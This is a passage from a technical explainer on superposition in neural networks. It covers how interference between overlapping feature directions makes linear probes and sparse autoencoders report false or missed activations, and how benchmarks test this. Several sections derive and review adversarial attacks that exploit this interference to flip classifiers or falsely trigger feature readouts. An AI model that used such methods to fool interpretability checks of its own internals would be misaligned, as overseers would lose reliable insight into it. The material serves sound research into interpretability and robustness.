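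For example, let |wᵢ|² be 0.2. On familiar inputs where the feature is active at strength 1, it contributes 0.2 to the readout and the features active alongside it contribute 0.8, so the readout is exactly 1. On familiar inputs without the feature, the other contributions cancel and the readout is exactly 0. A test on any number of these inputs would find no errors in the feature's label, because they never separate the feature from the combination of features that usually accompanies it. If the feature appears without that combination, the readout is only 0.2, a missed activation. If the same combination appears without the feature, the readout is 0.8, a false activation.

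Real text has weaker correlations than this, and the networks trained on it have a ReLU and a negative bias. As in the "Beatles" example, the ReLU and bias help prevent false activations when the words that usually accompany a word appear without it. They also weaken the readout when the word appears among words it rarely occurs with. "Christmas" is common enough to have a fairly long direction of its own, and the network always detects it to some extent, but its readout is only 0.2 instead of 1 when it appears alone, and the words that usually accompany it supply much of the rest.

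The network relies more on context to reconstruct rarer words. In every held-out sample that contains "mbar", the abbreviation for millibar, words such as "barometric" help the network reconstruct it. In an unusual context, the network fails to reconstruct it at all.

So in these networks, a broken correlation is more likely to cause a missed activation than a false one. False activations are still possible because training sets the bias to a fixed value that suits the contexts in the training text. A page with many more weather terms than usual could overcome the bias even without "mbar". Prieto and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Their held-out samples come from the same Wikipedia text as the training samples, so the reconstruction scores apply to text where the correlations still hold.

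These results seem to conflict with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that appear together. Much of the difference comes from how much room the layers had for their features. When Prieto and colleagues made their layers wider, the directions also became closer to perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features moved close together when room was short, and that the network merged them in the tightest cases. If features a and b are always active together, a network with room for only one direction stores their sum and discards their difference. An input with b alone at strength 1 then gives the same activations as an input with both at strength 0.5, so no readout can distinguish them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on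 correlation alone.

Developers often train language models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which is one reason to expect the models to rely on context to some degree. A network that gives each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 needs a total squared length of 10,000, but a linear network of width 1,000 that relies on correlations needs only 1,000, so its penalty is smaller. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay made their networks group related words more strongly, and researchers have reported similar groups of related features in language models.

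Such groups don't confirm that the labels are right. Prieto and colleagues found the same meaningful groups among words that their networks reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of the variance explained. A direction labelled "mbar" can lie among other weather terms because the network infers "mbar" from words that tend to appear with it, without storing much about whether "mbar" itself is present.

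Presenting a word alone exposes this dependence. This is easy in these networks because their input is a list of words. To test a language model, a researcher would have to write some passages that contain the concept without the others that usually appear with it, and some that contain those others without the concept. Adding more ordinary text doesn't help much, because the concepts usually appear together there.

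## Measuring false activations where the true features are known

Suppose a researcher writes passages that separate Hebrew from the contexts it usually appears in, and the Hebrew detector activates on one that contains no Hebrew. The activation may be false, or the model might use the direction for something broader than the label, such as all right-to-left scripts, and the passage might contain some Arabic. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can be certain which explanation is right. With synthetic data, the researcher decides which features each input contains, so an activation is false if the researcher generated the input without the readout's feature.

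### The test procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose N directions in d dimensions. For each input, draw a small set of active features and their strengths.
2. Compute each input's activation vector with the earlier formula, leaving out the residual.
3. Reserve some combinations of features for testing, so that they never occur in the training data.
4. Fit the readout to the training data. A linear probe learns from the true strengths. A sparse autoencoder sees only the activation vectors, so the researcher has to match its latents to features afterwards.
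5. Generate new inputs, and score the readout separately on familiar combinations and on the reserved ones.

The most useful scores here are precision and recall. Precision is the share of a readout's activations that occur on inputs containing the feature, so false activations lower it. Recall is the share of inputs containing the feature that activate the readout, so missed activations lower it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

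Precision also depends on how common the feature is among the test inputs. Suppose a readout activates on 99% of the inputs that contain its feature and on 1% of those that don't. Its precision is 99% if half the test inputs contain the feature, but 17% if only one in 500 does. A test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can therefore make a rare feature's label look far more reliable than it is.

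### Why a straight boundary bends

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to compare linear probes, sparse autoencoders and a slower method that solves each input separately. Its smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with strengths between 0 and 1 and at most two features active at once. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The task is to read out whether the strength of feature 1 is above 0.5.

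In the three-dimensional space of feature strengths, the boundary x₁ = 0.5 is a flat plane. After compression to two dimensions, its position depends on which other feature is active. If feature 2 is active, changing its strength moves the activation vector along feature 2's direction without changing feature 1's strength, so the boundary is a line parallel to that direction. If feature 3 is active, the boundary is parallel to feature 3's direction instead. The two lines meet where only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.5, and the boundary bends there unless the directions of features 2 and 3 are exactly opposite.

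A linear probe can't follow the bend. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart and, as in the paper, feature 1's direction has length 2 and the others have length 1. A probe that is perfect on the training data then has the readout x₁ − ½x₃, where −½ is its overlap with feature 3. Training doesn't correct this overlap because feature 3 appears in the training data only when feature 1 is absent, and a negative readout is correct there. When features 1 and 3 appear together at strengths 0.7 and 1, the readout is 0.2 and the probe misses feature 1. Across all held-out inputs, it misses half of those with feature 1 above 0.5, so its accuracy is 75%.

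The activations still contain the information, though. By symmetry, a second probe has the readout x₁ − ½x₂. The larger of the two readouts exactly equals x₁ whenever feature 1 is active with one of the others, and it is never positive when feature 1 is absent. Taking the larger value is nonlinear, so it can follow the bend.

All the errors in this example are misses, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues chose angles that keep the three pairs of features in separate regions of the plane. A false activation would require a positive overlap with feature 3.

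### Solving each input separately

A linear probe applies the same formula to every input, and so does the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Per-input sparse coding instead starts from the activation vector h and a dictionary of directions, and searches for the strengths that minimise

½|h − Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

As in the training of a sparse autoencoder, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that favours using few features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. It then adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error and moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount, repeating these two steps a hundred times or more.

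This can remove the false activation in the Hebrew example. Suppose the six properties on the English page have orthogonal directions and λ is 0.1. The solution gives each property a strength of 0.9 and Hebrew exactly zero. The unexplained part of the activation vector is 0.1 times the sum of the six directions, and its inner product with the Hebrew direction is 0.06. This is less than λ, so adding any Hebrew would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. A linear probe reads 0.6 from the same vector because it doesn't account for the other features that already explain it.

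Per-input inference fails if too many features are active, and recovery theorems give conditions under which it is guaranteed to work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which active features partly cancel, like the opposing pairs and triangles of the toy model. Per-input inference would also get these examples wrong.

### Scores on new combinations

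In their main experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions. Each input had ten active features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other nine came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the held-out data. The second-half features did appear in training, but never with feature 1. The task was again to decide whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5, using the same kind of classifier trained on each method's output.

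With the true dictionary, per-input inference was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so superposition itself did not make the task impossible. Real applications have to learn the dictionary from data. With up to 500 features, sparse coding with a learned dictionary reached 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but with many more features it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations at any size. In a separate experiment with 100 features and at least 1,000 training inputs, sparse coding scored 88%, the linear probe scored 68%, and every autoencoder scored lower than the probe. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

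These accuracies do not measure false activations in the strict sense, because feature 1 is active in every held-out input. They can show whether a readout misjudges the feature's strength, but not whether it reports the feature when it is absent. Measuring false activations would require a second held-out set in which feature 1 is absent and the other features appear in new combinations.

A different measurement from the same study comes closer. It matches each latent to a feature and checks whether the matched feature is present when the latent is active. With 5,000 features, ten of them active, the results were:

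| Autoencoder | Active latents per input | Precision | Correct activations per input | False activations per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | 1.1 | 119 |
| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 299 |
| Top-K | about 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 10 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents, so about the right number activate, but nearly all are the wrong ones. Choosing latents at random would give a precision of 0.002.

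We shouldn't expect precision this low in practice, because the experiments across different sizes used only 5,000 training inputs and researchers use far more data for language models. Each feature was active in only about ten of those inputs when there were 5,000 features. With 100 features, the Top-K autoencoder had a precision of 0.49. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of their latents on each input, and their precision of about 0.1 was no better than chance.

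### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

The amortisation gap is the difference in accuracy between a fixed encoder and per-input inference. An autoencoder could perform badly because of its encoder or because it learned the wrong dictionary. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They then paired latents with features and averaged the correlations between their strengths, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

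After the swap, the autoencoders still scored about 0.15 to 0.4, while sparse coding that learned its own dictionary scored 0.75 to 0.95. Changing the penalty λ helped a little. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the score of some autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

The learned directions had the right lengths but were poorly aligned with the true directions. With 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.35, and sparse coding did no better at learning a dictionary of that size. A latent whose direction lies between those of two unrelated features responds to both. More exact inference then estimates the mixture's strength more accurately, but the latent's label is still wrong. This hidden polysemanticity comes from the autoencoder and can occur even where the model's own features barely overlap.

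Top-K autoencoders were a partial exception to the paper's conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and per-input inference on their dictionary scored 0.87 on new combinations. In the experiment that varied the amount of training data, also with 100 features, Top-K autoencoders using their own encoders scored only about 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations. This suggests that the encoder was the weaker part in that case.

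A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily help. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder in the three-feature example, it recovered the two training pairs almost perfectly. But it assigned every input with features 1 and 3 to one of those pairs. Both pairs include feature 2, so each of these inputs had a false activation of feature 2 and a missed activation of feature 1 or 3.

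More data didn't solve the problem for the autoencoders either. With 100 features, sparse coding's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and Top-K autoencoders improved only slightly with up to 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU autoencoder got worse.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that recovery also depends on how common the features are. They put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents. When all features were equally common, a Top-K autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, Top-K recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet all four designs explained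 about 71% of the variance in the activations, so a good reconstruction score is not evidence that a rare feature has its own latent.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, by training classifiers on each method's output for eight sets of texts. On Pythia, the average accuracy was 92.4% with sparse coding and 92.2% with either an autoencoder or the raw activations, a difference about as large as its uncertainty. On Gemma, sparse coding scored 95.8%, the raw activations 95.6% and a Top-K autoencoder 94.6%. Sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight sets. So per-input inference is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, the size used for Gemma. But the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts from training, so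 the failure on new combinations has been shown only in synthetic data.

### A larger test with more realistic features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active on an average input. The most common features are active on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if a general one such as "dog" is. Specific features under the same general feature are never active together. The benchmark also includes weak correlations between features.

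On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar largest overlap. But this comparison doesn't cover total interference. By the earlier formula, interference in the benchmark has a standard deviation of √(34/768), or about 0.21. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it would need about 100 active features to match this. If more are active, the benchmark is too easy in this respect.

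Linear probes did very well, averaging 0.980 precision, 0.968 recall and 99.98% accuracy on the 4,096 most common features. Over 4,096 probes, that accuracy amounts to about 0.8 errors per input, counting both false and missed activations. According to Decode Research's website, which documents the benchmark, about 25 of these features are active on an average input, so probes that never activated would still be 99.4% accurate.

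These results also provide a check on the estimate for random directions. For 34 equally strong active features, each read out along its own direction, the estimate gives a best threshold of about 0.7 and roughly 3.6 errors per input. The trained probes made less than a quarter as many errors. One likely reason is that training can reduce a probe's overlap with the most common features while increasing its overlap with rare ones, whereas the estimate treats all features as equally common. If so, the probes would make more errors on inputs with unusually many rare features, but the benchmark does not test those inputs separately.

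The autoencoders were less accurate than the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million inputs. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the activations from small groups of latents as well as from the full set, had the best average F1 score, about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for the probes. The paper plots precision and recall without stating their values, but a latent with an F1 score of 0.88 must have both at or above about 0.79. If both were 0.88 for every latent, each input would have about three false activations and three missed ones among the 25 features.

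Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Each probe used its best threshold, but a latent counted as active at any output above zero. A higher threshold for the latents might remove some of their false activations, though it would also miss more weak features.

Several other factors affect the errors:

- **The number of active latents.** Autoencoders that use more latents per input have higher recall but lower precision.
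- **The size of the dictionary.** With only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. Stronger correlations between features make this more rewarding, and they slightly lowered the F1 scores.
- **The spread of strengths.** When strengths varied more, every design had a lower F1 score, because weak activations became hard to distinguish from interference.
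- **The amount of overlap.** With fewer dimensions, autoencoders that pick latents one at a time reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well. They were using the overlaps to fit the activations with the wrong features.

The linear probes' high scores are consistent with their poor results in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. With 34 of 16,384 features active, almost every test input in SynthSAEBench is a combination the probe has never seen. But the features co-occur with the same probabilities as in training, and no pair of features is held out for the test. The probes' precision of 0.98 therefore applies to familiar patterns of co-occurrence and could be much lower when those patterns change.

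### What carries over to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an autoencoder that fails on features that really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions. A method that passes could still fail on features with a more complicated structure, so failing is stronger evidence than passing. Even a failure may not fully carry over to language models, because the benchmark's directions don't reflect which features occur together, as a trained model's do.

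The finding that common quality scores can miss serious errors also applies to real models, because researchers use the same scores on them. The error rates shouldn't be applied to language models, because they depend on quantities that nobody knows for those models, such as how many features are active.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several of these scores on 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench. Probes that used the 16 most useful latents to detect a feature were more than 99% accurate for almost every autoencoder, even though the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The tests used equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature, so 99% accuracy is compatible with the 17% precision calculated above for a feature present on one input in 500. Another score, which measures how well researchers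 can remove an unwanted association by switching off latents, ranked an autoencoder with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma and Llama models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or encoder weights had to stay at or near random values. Automatically written labels predicted the activations of the best constrained version with a score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. A latent can therefore have a convincing label without matching one of the model's own features.

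Researchers can also use synthetic data to check a test before applying it to a language model. They can generate features with the same width and activation lengths as the real layer, plant a combination that causes a false activation, and see whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a clean result on the real model is little evidence that combinations of that kind are absent.

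## Searching for the combinations that interfere most

Planting a harmful combination in synthetic data is easy because interference is the sum of each active feature's strength times its overlap with the target. If no strength exceeds 1, the k features that interfere most are the k with the largest overlaps, all at strength 1. Someone who knows the feature directions can find them by sorting the features by overlap, without trying any combinations.

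The worst combinations of features interfere far more than typical ones. In the running example, a layer of 4,096 dimensions stores a million random directions, and their overlaps with a target are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/64. The m largest of N such overlaps add up to about Nφ(z)/64, where a fraction m/N of normal values lie more than z standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at z. The twelve largest overlaps (z = 4.22) add up to 0.83, and the hundred largest (z = 3.72) add up to 6.2. The typical spread of interference from 100 active features is 0.16, so the sum for the worst hundred is about 40 times as large.

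Random testing has no realistic chance of finding such a set, because twelve features drawn at random reach 0.8 about once in 10⁴⁹ draws. The length of the activation vector can stand in for k in the typical-case estimate, but it is little help in detecting such a set either. With the worst hundred features active, the vector has a length of 11.7 instead of the usual 10, as if 138 ordinary features were active. For that many features, the estimate predicts a spread of 0.18.

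An attacker can also raise many features slightly. Suppose the squares of the increases must sum to ε². The most effective attack raises each feature with a positive overlap in proportion to that overlap, which adds ε√(N/2d), or about 11ε, to the readout. Reaching 0.8 then takes an ε of 0.07, less than 1% of the Euclidean norm of an ordinary input's feature strengths. Half a million features rise by about 0.0001 each, so none would look active.

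Elhage and colleagues tried attacks of this kind on their toy networks, allowing decreases as well as increases, up to a tenth of the average input's length. They used the overlaps to calculate the best attack on each output, then kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. A calculation that ignores the ReLU and bias suggests why. The squared error that the best attack of length ε causes in a feature is ε² times the sum of the feature's squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, and that sum averages at least N/d, the number of features per dimension.

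They had first tried to find attacks by following the gradient, the direction of change that increases the error fastest. This worked poorly for very sparse inputs, even though harmful combinations existed, because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time. The gradient there is also zero, which gave the search no direction to follow. A gradient search that finds no false activations is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that there are none.

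### Deriving the best attack on a classifier

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers, whose readout directions are easy to find because they are the last layer's weights. The paper is a later version of the 2025 work on adversarial attacks and interference mentioned above, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

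Let wᵢ be the direction that input i adds to the layer, and let rₐ and r_b be the readout directions of classes a and b. The network prefers b to a when (r_b − rₐ)·h is positive. If an attacker changes each input i by δᵢ, this margin changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ (r_b·wᵢ − rₐ·wᵢ)

This is an inner product between the attacker's changes and a fixed list of numbers. For changes of a given total length, it is largest when the two lists are parallel, so the best attack is

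δᵢ ∝ r_b·wᵢ − rₐ·wᵢ

The attacker changes each input in proportion to the difference between two overlaps. If all the directions are perpendicular, this difference is nonzero only for the inputs for classes a and b, so the attacker must remove evidence for class a and add evidence for class b. In superposition, evidence for other classes also shifts the margin, so an attacker can change the answer while class a still has the most evidence.

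The arrangement of the directions matters as well as how crowded they are. Suppose class a points along (1, 0), class b along (0, 1), and a third class c lies halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). Class c overlaps equally with a and b, so the best attack from a to b doesn't change c's input. If c instead points along (0.71, −0.71), the attack changes its input by −1.41 for every −1 in a and +1 in b. The largest change is then to c, which is neither the right answer nor the attacker's target. Both arrangements have three directions in two dimensions, so they can't be told apart by N and d alone.

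The formula describes the best attack on any linear classifier of this form, including one with perpendicular directions. As Shi and colleagues point out, it therefore doesn't show on its own that superposition causes the vulnerability.

### Testing the prediction

Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task where they could check the right answer after any change to the input. Each input is a list of numbers, mostly zeros, giving the evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer. They searched for attacks using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps along the gradient while keeping the total change to the input within a limit.

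The attacks closely matched the changes the formula predicted. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random changes. Adding a ReLU and a bias made no difference in the two larger settings. Two search methods that don't use gradients matched less closely, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes.

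An independent replication obtained similarities of about 1.00 in all three settings, probably because its search continued after the first success. As a control, it also included random changes that happened to succeed, which had similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three settings. So selecting attacks that work explains much of the match with 6 classes, but little of it with 90.

More crowding made the networks easier to attack. The table gives the share of inputs that the networks still classified correctly under attack:

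| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replication trained its two-dimensional networks for four times as long and searched harder for attacks on the five-dimensional ones. The trend held, but individual figures changed by up to 19 percentage points, so they shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of superposition.

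When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. The 92.0% accuracy in the table seems to contradict this. One possible explanation is that accuracy also falls when the network was already wrong or when the change gives another class the most evidence, and neither counts as a successful attack.

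In another experiment, they forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. This suggests that a developer could protect a single important feature by reserving a dimension for it, although this would crowd the other features. The experiment covers only small classifiers.

### Finding harmful combinations in a different model

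An attacker may not need access to the target network. Rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. How similar independently trained networks become depends on the data. Only 5% of the attacks found on one network worked on another when the inputs were independent, compared with 33% when classes were active in pairs. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to be active together, the networks arranged their directions almost identically and 98% of the attacks worked. The replication found the same trend.

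Text contains many correlations, so two language models trained on similar text might share some of their harmful combinations. But Stevinson and colleagues did not test language models, and real correlations may constrain the feature directions much less than a single circular pattern does.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture similar to a language model's. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far the changed pixels pushed the image towards each class, and compared this with the overlaps in the last layer. They left out the original class and the class the attack produced, because including them would have inflated the match.

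For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation fell from 0.89 with a layer of two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In one attack, the pixel changes that made the network mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as expected from the overlaps.

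Part of the high correlation follows from the design, because the network computes all ten scores from the same two numbers in a two-dimensional layer. Any change that moves an image from "truck" towards "car" must also shift the other eight scores, according to their directions in that layer. The correlation shows that interference determines what else an attack disturbs, but not that interference makes the attack possible.

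Accuracy under attack is more informative about the cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between the CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 58% for the narrow network and 89% for the wide one, so the attacks turned about 80% of the narrow network's correct answers into wrong ones, and about 85% of the wide network's. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with width, so Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly flat accuracy under attack as a sign that vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity. But these networks also remained easy to attack when their class directions barely overlapped. Overlaps between features in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, could still be responsible.

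A wide layer doesn't guarantee small overlaps, either. Even with no narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the representation mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Estimates of interference that set d to the layer's width may therefore need a smaller value.

### A 3 and a 0 that look like a 5

The attacks described so far make small changes to many inputs, whereas the Hebrew example combines a few ordinary features at full strength. Wilkinson and Anley, at the security company NCC Group, demonstrated this kind of failure on handwritten digits in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*.

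Their network learns features of the digits and splits into two branches. One branch classifies directly from the features, while the other first compresses them into two dimensions and expands them again. On ordinary test images, the compressed branch was almost as accurate as the direct one (94.3% versus 95.8%). In the compressed space, however, the features for 5 lie between those for 3 and 0.

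Wilkinson and Anley drew a 3 and a 0 on top of each other, in pure black and white. Before compression, only three features were active, all for 3s or 0s. After compression, the features for 5 were also active, and the network classified the image as a 5. This is a false activation in the strict sense, because the 5 features were inactive in the same network before they had to share dimensions. A person who understood the features could draw the image by eye, without finely adjusting pixels.

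Nearly 40 features share two dimensions here, so a combination of two digits is enough. To see whether a few features could also be enough in a language model, Wilkinson and Anley examined a public sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on one of Google's Gemma 2 models. On average, a latent's direction had an overlap of 0.49 with the direction it overlapped most, and 0.25 with the 27th. Any four of those 27 could therefore add up to about 1, as much as the latent's own feature at full strength.

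Random directions overlap much less. Among 65,000 of them in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a typical direction's largest overlap would be about 0.09. But this comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because latents with large overlaps often have related meanings, and Wilkinson and Anley did not separate these from unrelated ones. If four latents for Jewish history, Israeli place names, Yiddish and religious texts together activate a Hebrew latent, the label "Hebrew" is too narrow, and the cause may have little to do with a shortage of dimensions. Wilkinson and Anley also compared the decoder's directions with one another, whereas a latent's activation depends on its encoder weights and threshold. They did not attack a language model.

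### Does removing superposition make networks robust?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. In a brief experiment, Elhage and colleagues found that it did, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input vector's length to eliminate superposition entirely.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests the connection between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions, using toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased the number stored per dimension, and vulnerability increased with it, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the overlaps between features. Training on attacked inputs lowered both, and the robust networks had about half the average interference.

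Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed opposing pairs. The study doesn't explain why, but the drop is plausibly due to the ReLU. Each feature in a pair overlaps only with its opposite, and that overlap is negative, so increasing other features can't falsely activate it. The robust networks were also harder to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. Both results suggest that vulnerability depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

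The same study measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. With a fixed number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which the study interprets as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the alternative explanations. For example, a robust network might discard fine detail in its images, which would make its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much.

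Attacks on ResNet18 also activated more latents. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a many-step attack. This could be because attackers switch on many features to exploit their overlaps, or because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images needs more latents to describe unusual activations.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robustness and superposition can rise together. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs, and define the number of effective features as

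F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

Training on attacked inputs increased F when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and reduced it when the task was hard or capacity was limited. The pattern held across several network types, including ResNet18, and three image datasets. Bereska and colleagues conclude that superposition doesn't simply cause vulnerability.

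Their measure, F, increases when activation spreads more evenly over the latents, as in the example with four latents, even if the network stores no new features and their overlaps stay the same. It also depends on the autoencoder, which may split one feature into several latents. More features can also do less harm if training arranges them so that their overlaps don't add up. The two results for larger networks may not conflict. The ResNet18 models in the autoencoder study classify ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories, which is a hard task for a fairly small network, and Bereska and colleagues would expect robust training to reduce the feature count there.

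The toy experiments are strong evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, at least when an attacker can set the inputs freely. It is probably not necessary, because small changes to thousands of pixels can add up even in a classifier that stores only one feature, and networks can also learn patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb. It is unknown how often superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in large networks, and Shi and colleagues consider the existing measurements too indirect to settle the question.

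### Which combinations can an input produce?

Interference can still mislead a readout even if most adversarial examples have other causes. But the worst combination in a sorted list is only dangerous if some input can activate it. Every combination is possible in the toy networks because their input is the list of features, but an attacker of a language model has to choose words, and each word changes many features at once.

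Some combinations are impossible because the features exclude each other. A passage can't be both the first sentence of a document and the last sentence of a long one. Others are difficult to produce because a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each token, and features only interfere if they are active in the same vector. On the English web page, the chess notation might be at the top and the price in yen at the bottom. Their contributions add up only if attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, brings both into the same vector. Wilkinson and Anley see this as a serious obstacle, because it isn't clear how to make attention collect features that rarely belong together. Text also changes by whole tokens, so an attacker can't raise half a million features by 0.0001 each, as small pixel changes might in an image.

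Random directions give a rough idea of how much such restrictions help. Suppose only some of the million features can be combined freely, and that their overlaps with the target are no different from those of the rest:

| Features that can be combined freely | Number needed to pass 0.8 | Readout from the worst 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 2.7 |
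| 200 | 35 | 1.2 |

Showing that 99.9% of the features can't take part provides little protection, because it less than doubles the number an attacker needs. The normal distribution falls off so steeply that the largest overlaps in a small pool aren't much smaller than those in a large one. A limit on how many features can be active at once helps much more, since even the worst ten of the million together reach only about 0.7.

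The table probably overstates the danger from familiar combinations, because training has had many chances to correct their overlaps. It is more relevant to combinations that an attacker can make but that hardly ever appear in the training data, such as the 3 drawn over a 0.

False activations in one layer could also make more combinations reachable in the next. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that an attacker can exploit interference at each layer and pass the errors to the next. A feature could then contribute to a harmful combination without its concept appearing in the input, so rules about which concepts can occur together in a text don't exclude such cases.

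If the directions are accurate and the limits on k and the strengths hold, a sorted list of overlaps gives an upper limit on the interference from the listed features, though this may be far above anything an input can produce. A search through actual inputs gives a lower limit on the worst case, because a harder search may find something worse. In the running example, the upper limit for 100 features is 6.2, so if a search reaches only 0.3, the true worst case could be anywhere between the two.

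## Checking features in trained language models

A researcher who wants to check a label in a language model has no complete list of features to sort by overlap, and usually has only a latent from a sparse autoencoder, a short description of it and plenty of text. The basic check has three steps:

1. Collect inputs that activate the latent, sampling evenly across its whole range of strengths.
2. Decide for each input whether the labelled concept is present, and calculate the precision separately for weak, medium and strong activations.
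3. Repeat the first two steps on a different kind of text.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

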